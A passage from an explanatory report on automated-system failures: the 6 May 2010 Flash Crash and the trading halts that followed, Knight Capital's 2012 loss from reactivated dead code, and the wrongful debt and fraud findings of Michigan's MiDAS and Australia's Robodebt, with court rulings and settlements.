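| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 5,280 |
| 10 | 989 | 1,952 | 13,038 |

The feedback soon dies away in the first two columns of sales, but not in the last, because 12 × 9% is 1.08, which is above 1, like the booksellers' growth factor. With a 9% rule, the feedback stops dying away at just over eleven changes of hands. The real figure for 6 May is unknown, since other traders had their own reasons to trade more that afternoon.

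The order of events fits the Amazon example. High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these to reduce their risk. In the same four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3%.

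Then the high-frequency traders began trading mostly with one another. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The CFTC and SEC call this the "hot-potato" effect. These trades made up about 49% of all trading in that period, so the total was around 55,000 contracts. A full minute at that pace would have led the program to sell almost 20,000 contracts in the next minute. By 2:45:28, the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts.

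### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had already fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes without triggering it, because Stop Logic responded only to impending chains of stop orders. A stop order becomes an order to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. The resulting sale can lower the price enough to trigger another stop order, and so on. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the exchange paused trading if such a chain was about to move the E-mini by more than six index points, which was less than 0.6%.

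During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, and the price steadied and soon rose. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said its safeguards had worked as designed. Its chief executive, Craig Donohue, told a regulators' advisory committee that June that the pause had given the exchange a chance to find buyers, according to CME Group. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to judge a price and act, so programs probably placed many of the new buy orders.

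Meanwhile, the fund's program was still selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and finished at about 2:51, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before the pause. Yet the price rose rapidly. This is strong evidence that the program's selling could bring down the market only while there were too few buyers.

### Shares at a penny and at $100,000

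The fall spread from futures to shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit when two prices that should match differ. They bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares, or funds that hold the same shares as the index, and their selling pushed those prices down too.

At about 2:45 pm, many firms' share-trading programs paused automatically. The firms had built in these pauses so that people could check what was happening before trading resumed. Those people had good reasons to hesitate, because the prices might have been bad data, or the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave a firm with only half of a transaction. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew completely, and some that resumed trading by hand could follow only a few securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

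The exchanges stayed open all this time, and orders to sell at whatever price was available kept arriving, many of them from small investors' stop orders. In some securities, the only buy orders left were "stub quotes", which market makers posted at absurd prices to satisfy a rule requiring them always to quote both a buying and a selling price. Nobody expected these quotes to lead to trades, but with no better bids available, some shares sold for a penny. Stub quotes on the selling side similarly led some buyers to pay $100,000 for a share.

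Human oversight therefore did harm here, even though each firm used it sensibly. When the firms paused their own trading, the market lost the traders who usually take the other side of an order, while everyone else's orders kept coming. The Chicago pause, by contrast, stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

These absurd trades were a small part of that afternoon's trading. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors traded about two billion shares, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, agreed to cancel all of these trades. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* puts the number at nearly 21,000.

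The 60% cutoff was hard on investors whose sales fell just short of it. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40 pm, an investor who sold it at $16 got it back, while one who sold at $17 permanently lost $23.

### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC describe a large automated sale that set off a crash in a market already under strain, and reactions by other programs that made it worse. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summarised the findings as "there was no one culprit". The figures partly support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, long-term sellers, including the fund, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and the fund's 35,000 were less than half of these. But long-term buyers took only about 50,000. Without the fund's sales, buying and selling would have roughly balanced, if the buyers had still bought as much at higher prices. The regulators' account leaves open why so few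 other buyers appeared until the pause.

CME Group objected that the order was a genuine hedge, and that it made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of those traded while it was running. The first figure fairly shows how large the market was, but the second means very little because the program was set to sell 9% of the volume. Its share would have stayed near 9% however fast it sold and however much of the volume came from traders reselling to one another. CME Group also had an interest in the answer, since it ran the market where the fall began.

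Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions, and divided them into High Frequency Traders, which did far more of the trading, and Market Makers. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour on the first three days, so that an account that traded differently during the crash would stay in its group. They then compared how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second.

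The High Frequency Traders kept the same trading pattern when prices fell, while the Market Makers changed theirs. This is evidence against the idea that the fast programs malfunctioned or suddenly began working against the market. They could still have contributed to the crash, just as profnath's rule contributed to the Amazon spiral without changing. On the three calmer days, prices tended to rise in the second after High Frequency Traders bought. This is consistent with a theory that they profit by accepting out-of-date offers before slower traders can withdraw them.

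Perhaps the more useful finding is that the two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. The fast traders could pass contracts along but could not hold many of them, so most had to end up with somebody else. In the theory that Kirilenko and colleagues draw on, a large enough sale can crash a market without any bad news, because these middlemen will buy more only at a much lower price. The study is not fully independent of the official account, because an early version informed the regulators' report and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

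Even the fund's part is disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately with waiting buyers, in which case it could hardly have pushed the price down directly. Against this, Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available, and half were limit orders, which set a worst acceptable price. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down, which would help explain the missing buyers, since arbitrageurs depend on that link.

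In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, at the request of the United States. US authorities accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. They said he had used a program that day to keep large sell orders just above the market price and move them whenever the price came close. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

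Spoofing could explain part of the strain on the market before the crash, because traders who see large sell orders tend to lower their own prices. It explains the crash less well, because according to the authorities, Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40 pm, just before the steepest fall, and had used similar methods on many days without a crash. His guilty plea established that he had deceived other traders, but no court had to decide how much he contributed to the crash.

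The fund's order, thin buying and the fast traders' limited capacity together explain most of what happened in the E-mini. Sarao may have made the buying thinner. The penny trades also required stub quotes and firms that had stopped trading.

### Trading halts since 2010

The United States already had a market-wide trading halt in 2010, but it required the Dow to fall at least 10%, and a 10% fall triggered it only before 2:30 pm. The halt did not apply on 6 May because the Dow fell slightly less than 10% and the crash came shortly after 2:30 pm.

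The SEC and the exchanges soon began a six-month trial of trading halts for individual shares. If an S&P 500 share moved by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes, PLANSPONSOR reported. Such a rule misses slower falls, so a share that lost 9% every five minutes would be down 43% after half an hour without triggering a halt. The rule also acts too late to prevent a trade at a stub quote, because a single trade can take a share from $40 to a penny before the halt begins.

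Later rules dealt with the second problem. The SEC banned stub quotes at the end of 2010. In 2013, the exchanges began replacing the single-share halts with a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading pauses for five minutes. The band works like a maximum price in a repricer, except that it moves with the market. New market-wide halts also took effect in 2013. For most of the day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and so does a 13% fall. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

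On 24 August 2015, the single-share system paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. These funds trade like shares but hold many companies' shares, so market makers struggled to value a fund while some of its holdings weren't trading. Scott and Yampolskiy cite that year's flash crashes as evidence that the remedies had not worked. That is a little harsh, since the bands were meant to limit absurd trades and could not guarantee calm markets. But pausing securities one at a time repeated a problem from 2010, when firms each stopped trading on their own while the rest of the market continued.

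The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The index did not reach the 13% level on any of them. This is only weak evidence that the halts helped, because nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them. The bad news was also real, so there was less reason to expect a quick rebound like the one in 2010.

### The crash under the four descriptors

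| Descriptor | The crash of 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|
| Where the fault lay | Mainly the interaction; also the goal given to the selling program, which left out price |
| Degree of human agency | Somebody could have foreseen it; a spoofer aimed to mislead other traders, but is not known to have aimed for a crash |
| When introduced and when shown | Selling program's settings introduced by 2:32 pm that day, stub quotes long before; shown from about 2:41 pm |
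| How preventable | The unlimited sale: trivially, by the fund. The penny trades: with some difficulty, by exchanges and regulators. The whole fall: with great difficulty |

Scott and Yampolskiy classify the crash as both an accidental and a malicious financial loss to individuals and corporations. They rate it preventable with great difficulty and trace it to design and testing. They blame trading programs that were poorly prepared for large numbers of malicious, strategically placed orders. This explanation fits the case against Sarao much better than the regulators' account, in which the largest order was not malicious.

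Their choice of stage is also doubtful, because Waddell & Reed chose the settings when it used the program, so at least that part of the fault belongs to operation. "Accidental" is too generous, since the company had taken price into account in its earlier sale and presumably knew why. It could have seen that selling $4.1 billion of contracts regardless of price was risky, even without foreseeing that some shares would trade for a penny.

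The rating of "great difficulty" is easier to defend if it covers the whole event. The fund could easily have set its program to stop selling below a certain price, but the program would then have stopped while the market was falling and left the fund without much of the protection it wanted. Other investors were also selling heavily, and a price limit on one order would not have restrained their selling.

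## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: old code switched on by a partial update

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fault lay inside one company, whereas the 2010 crash had involved many firms' programs. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an administrative order, describes the failure step by step. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested in court.

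### What an order router does

Knight's trading made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of it went through SMARS, an order router (a program that decides where to send each order). If a customer wants 1,000 shares, there may be no single exchange offering that many at a good price, so the router splits the customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to different exchanges. If child orders for 400 and 300 shares succeed, the router should order only the remaining 300 and then stop. It has to keep an accurate count of the shares already bought, because otherwise it will keep buying after the parent order is filled.

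In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) scheme that offered small investors better prices. Knight had a commercial reason to be ready on time because, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the scheme was partly meant to take business from Knight, which handled many small investors' orders itself. The SEC approved the scheme on 3 July, and it started on 1 August.

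### The old function and the reused flag

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, presumably because no one expected to run it again.

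Programmers often control a piece of code with a flag, a stored "yes" or "no", so that they can switch the code on or off without rewriting it. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019), which opens with the Knight case, warns that each flag makes a program more complex. Knight's new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A "yes" safely started the new function on servers with the new code, where Knight had replaced Power Peg, but it would start Power Peg on any server with the old code.

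From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes the omission to an installation script that failed silently, but the SEC found that the technician did not copy the code. Comparing the code on all eight servers would have revealed the omission in either case.

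A new flag would probably have made the mistake harmless. The eighth server would have had no code that responded to the flag, so at worst some customers might have missed the new scheme on its first day.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened at 9:30 am, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete but did not send that information to SMARS.

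In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders from small investors led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. There were almost 19,000 trades for each parent order, and about 1,500 trades a second overall. The average trade was about 100 shares, so no single trade would have looked strange.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74 it was "short" by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. A general rise or fall in the market would have cost it little, because the two sides nearly balanced. It lost money mainly because its own orders had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software rose from $3.50 at the previous night's close to more than $14, according to *Knight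 Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) adds that other firms' programs detected the errors and traded against Knight.

Knight could not undo most of these trades. The NYSE cancelled only those at least 30% away from the opening price, which involved just six stocks, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. Regulators had clarified the cancellation rules after the 2010 crash. The clearer rules made it safer for other firms to keep trading in 2012, but left Knight with the cost of its error.

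Knight first put the loss at $440 million. It later reported $461.1 million, which included related costs. WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* gives the trading loss alone as $457.6 million.

### Why removing the new code made matters worse

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They suspected the new code because they had just installed it, and they removed it from the seven servers where it was working. As a result, all eight servers now ran Power Peg when they received orders with the flag set to "yes", and those orders kept arriving.

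If each server received an equal share of the orders, the proportion going wrong would have risen from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not say when the staff removed the code or how much the removal added to the loss.

Rolling back to the last working version, normally a sensible response, works only if everything else is rolled back too. Knight restored the old code but kept the new use of the flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists automated rollback among the controls the case calls for, but an automated rollback would have caused the same problem faster unless it also reset the flag. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been safer because it would have worked whatever the cause.

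### Ninety-seven e-mails

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 am, some customers' orders for the early trading session caused an internal system to send e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff.

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not generally read them when they arrived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls them alerts and recommends more discipline in handling alerts. More discipline helps when people ignore messages they are supposed to read, but apparently nobody at Knight had the job of reading these.

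The wording would not have helped much either. Power Peg had been out of use for nine years, so a newer employee might never have heard of it, and "disabled" sounds reassuring when it describes a function that nobody wants. An employee who knew the router's history would have realised that the name should no longer appear. A useful alert would have told a particular person on duty to stop sending orders for the new scheme until somebody had checked the servers.

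The e-mails could still have helped after 9:30, because they named both the router and the old function, but nobody used them to find the fault. According to Bloomberg News, Knight's staff looked through eight sets of software before they found it.

### People who saw the problem and could not stop it

Other warnings did reach people. When the market opened, PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk, showed senior staff that large holdings were building up. The holdings were in an account that temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account collected trades from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where the holdings had come from.

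PMON relied entirely on people to notice a problem. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limit for each account, so anyone watching had to know the limits already. Its figures were least reliable during heavy trading, because it ran late.

Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a press report that NYSE officials telephoned Knight at about 9:35 am to ask about the unusual price swings. According to the report, they called several times and eventually shut the firm off, but the SEC says Knight stopped the orders itself. If the time of the first call is right, the NYSE had alerted Knight about 40 minutes before the trading ended.

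These people knew that something was wrong, but not which action would help. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Without one, an employee who cut off the router would have been responsible for stopping customers' orders, perhaps over a fault that a colleague was about to fix. Bloomberg News reported that the 45-minute delay puzzled some securities professionals, because firms can typically disable a trading program instantly.

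### What the market access rule required

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, and they had to start complying in July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. In particular, they must reject orders that are clearly wrong or duplicated, or that would take the firm past a preset limit on its total exposure.

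The SEC did not penalise Knight for having a bug. It penalised the firm for lacking the controls that should have limited the damage:

| What Knight lacked | How the SEC treated it |
|---|---|
| A check on orders as they left SMARS | Breach of the requirement to block wrong and duplicated orders |
| A firm-wide exposure limit that could stop orders | Breach of the requirement for preset capital limits |
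| Adequate procedures for installing new code and testing old code | Breach of the general duty to manage risk |
| Guidance for staff during an incident | Breach of the same general duty |
| Staff who monitored the 97 e-mails | No separate breach, but the SEC said that including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the events |

The SEC also found that Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete and that its reviews were inadequate. When the rule came in, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The rule requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice.

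Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to set prices on the Monday morning. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its losses from the failure, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The order also covered breaches of short-sale rules, because Knight had not marked its unintended short sales as such or arranged to borrow the shares. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. In 2017, FINRA's *Market Access Controls* reported that some firms still fell short on preset limits and on monitoring their total exposure.

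### What a hard limit would have changed

Knight already had some limits. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop any orders. Another control kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not cover the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had, it would have checked only the price of each order and not the total, which was Knight's problem.

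Knight's $460 million loss averages about $10.2 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Its final holdings, long and short positions combined, came to $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. At that pace, Knight would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second.

The loss did not in fact build up evenly. Part of it came afterwards, when Knight had to trade its way out of the unwanted holdings, as the firm's statement in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) explains. Large holdings also cost more per share to sell, because each sale pushes the price down further. If the cost per share rises in proportion to the number of shares, then twice the holdings means four times the loss. The last column below shows the loss on that assumption, with holdings still growing at a steady pace:

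| Stop after | Holdings | Loss at the average rate | Loss if twice the holdings cost four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10.2 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51.1 million | $5.7 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.48 billion | $102.2 million | $22.7 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

The first minutes could also have been more expensive than the last column suggests, because the gaps between buying and selling prices are very wide when the market opens. The data company Nanex made this point in an analysis that the pseudonymous blogger Durden reposted. Nanex also saw trading drop suddenly at 9:48 and 9:52. Its theory that Knight had released a testing program by accident does not match the SEC's findings, but the drops are further evidence that the pace varied.

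On either calculation, stopping within a minute would have cost Knight about as much as the October 2011 mistake, or less. The firm survived that loss without outside help. After the August failure, it needed $400 million from a group of investors, who took most of the company in return. Knight came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). *Software Development with Feature Toggles* wrongly says that it went bankrupt.

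A limit for the whole firm is hard to set, because a broker with a tenth of the market needs room for large holdings on an ordinary day, and stopping all its trading by mistake would hurt customers. If Knight had allowed $1 billion above its normal holdings, trading would have stopped after nearly seven minutes, with about $69 million lost at the average rate of loss. A separate limit for SMARS could have been much lower and would have stopped only the router. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit or loss.

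A check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have worked better still. If a customer had asked for 1,000 shares, the check would have blocked any trading beyond 1,000, and Knight would not have had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The check would have needed its own count, because the router had failed by not keeping one.

A limit is also weaker if people can override it without review. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports a recent settlement under the same rule, in which the broker was fined $85,000. The exchange alleged that until July 2025 the firm had no adequate system for reviewing traders' overrides of its "soft blocks".

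### Knight under the four descriptors

| Descriptor | Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Where the fault lay | One component, the router; a partial update switched on its defective function |
| Degree of human agency | Somebody could have foreseen it |
| When introduced and when shown | Counting moved in 2005, server missed in late July 2012; shown by e-mail from about 8:01 am on 1 August and in the market from 9:30 am |
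| How preventable | The partial update: trivially, by a second technician. The size of the loss: with some difficulty, by Knight, through automatic limits |

Hindsight is less of a problem here than in most cases, because the market access rule already required limits that would work whatever the cause of a failure. Nobody at Knight needed to predict that a forgotten function would start running on one server. Knight's staff had discussed the rule in 2011 and concluded that the firm complied.

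## Benefit systems that accused people automatically: Michigan and Australia

Knight's router lost the firm more than $460 million, so the firm had a strong reason to stop it quickly. When a benefits agency's automated system makes mistakes, most of the harm falls on other people, and the agency may collect money as a result. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money from several hundred thousand welfare recipients, using a calculation that could produce debts they didn't owe.

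### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to the University of Michigan (2024), the state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue. The fullest description of the system is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five people the agency had accused. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed decision rules that the agency supplied.

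MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what people had claimed. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic letters, or 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, the system recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency.

Answering did not always help, because some of the multiple-choice answers led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant also wrote that any mistake was an honest one. MiDAS could not judge intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

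A mismatch could have an innocent cause. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks, while the state required her to report her income weekly. She divided each payment in half, but her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. If she earned $100 one week and $200 the next, she would have reported $150 for each, which gives the correct total but doesn't match her employer's figure for either week. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

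After a finding of fraud, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a list of overpayments. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had acted deliberately. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. If they didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill included $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

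Many people never saw the questionnaire or the notices. The agency posted them to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, or mailed them to old addresses. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, MiDAS also searched for fraud in claims from up to six years before its launch, which made outdated addresses more likely.

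In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounts that Grant Bauserman protested on time against a bill for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund six months later. It then reviewed the information he had sent, found that he had been entitled to his benefits, and returned the money.

Some of the people MiDAS accused were at fault. Two of the five people in the Cahoo case later admitted fraud in agreements with the agency while they were going through bankruptcy, though one of them still testified that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake.

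### What the state's own reviews found

The 93% error rate usually given for MiDAS's fraud findings comes from a review of 22,427 findings, of which the agency reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). A Guardian report in the AI Incident Database confirms that the computer had decided all of these cases. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases in total, so the review covered fewer than half of them.

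The agency finished a wider review in August 2017. It covered fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
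| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

The best figure for fully automatic findings is therefore 85%. If the earlier 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. A third figure, 92%, is the share of appeals in which fraud was not upheld. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud upheld in only 8% of appeals. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this rate is a poor guide to the error rate among people who didn't.

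The agency said that most of the people it cleared of fraud had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. They might still have had to repay the excess, but they would not have owed the penalty of up to four times that amount.

In other cases the agency had no sound evidence of an overpayment. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency had spread them evenly over the weeks, so a person who worked for half the quarter and claimed benefits for the other half would seem to have worked throughout. Khadija Cole's file recorded earnings of $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, which is a total of $9,534.85 divided by 13. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in which staff had played some part, and 72% of these reversals involved averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making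 progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice.

Findings that went to an investigator held up better, but their 44% error rate was still very high. Staff had to apply the same logic trees as the computer, so a careful employee could reach the same wrong answer. The two groups of cases may also have differed from the start, if the agency sent investigators the stronger or harder ones.

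The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised it to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the computer, which would have encouraged busy staff to agree. Michigan stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and later banned findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The 44% figure suggests that adding a person is not enough if the rules stay the same.

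### Court rulings and a $20 million settlement

A federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement that required the state to suspend collections and review its findings. The reviews led to $20.8 million in refunds. That is an average of about $470 for each of the roughly 44,000 reversals reported in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The average is low because the agency had often not yet collected anything. It also excludes other harm, such as the cost of bankruptcy, which three of the five people in the Cahoo case went through.

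Bauserman's class action sought damages as well as refunds. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before he sued. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by that date. The limit was especially hard on people who had never received a notice, since they were unlikely to sue over an accusation they didn't know about.

In July 2022, the same court ruled by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair process. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test, which weighs several factors in each case, and would have refused damages in this one. The court had to assume the allegations were true, so it never decided whether MiDAS had violated that right. Three months later,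 the state agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022).

The federal case went worse for the people accused. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. But in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the claims. In its opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court emphasised that the four remaining plaintiffs could have appealed to the agency, a judge and a commission before losing any money. No earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, and the court did not decide whether it was.

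### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, used the same shortcut over a longer period. It began in 2015 as a budget measure intended to recover about A$1.5 billion in overpaid benefits, according to *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt*, a Russian-language report by the Australian broadcaster SBS. The benefits agency, Centrelink, compared its own records with tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a yearly total. Income averaging divides that total equally among the year's 26 fortnights.

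Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She really earned A$2,000 a fortnight and then nothing. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. Suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. These amounts are simpler than the real rules, but they show how the debt arises:

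| While she was claiming | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The arithmetic is correct, but she owes nothing. Suppose her neighbour also earns A$26,000 from July to December, but hides it and claims benefits during those same months. At A$2,000 a fortnight he is entitled to nothing, so he owes the full A$7,150. Averaging gives him a debt of A$5,850, the same as hers, so the result doesn't show which of them claimed honestly, and it is A$1,300 less than he owes.

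Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But people often claim unemployment benefits because their income has just stopped, so the method was least reliable for the people the scheme applied to.

### What the Australian inquiries found

Centrelink sought unlawful debts from almost 500,000 people, according to SBS. One was Nicole Hibberd-Smith, who had started claiming benefits after her husband died unexpectedly. She was told by letter that she owed about A$3,000 and had to act quickly or face legal action. She tried a legal advice centre, gave up because of the waiting list, and borrowed money to pay. Centrelink took A$11,500 from another woman's bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026).

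The government stopped the scheme in 2019, the year the Federal Court found it unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses, reported in July 2023. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, and linked it to at least three known suicides. It also found that the scheme's automated averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

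The government had settled a first class action in 2020. TRT World reports that the settlement covered 400,000 people and included more than A$720 million in unlawfully claimed debts and A$112 million in compensation, an average of A$280 each. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the people affected went back to court and won a further A$475 million in a second settlement, which a court approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, above the A$1.5 billion it was meant to recover.

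In September 2026, the government was preparing a law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the income test exemption, a payout could reduce a person's benefits. The company that financed the class action has appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

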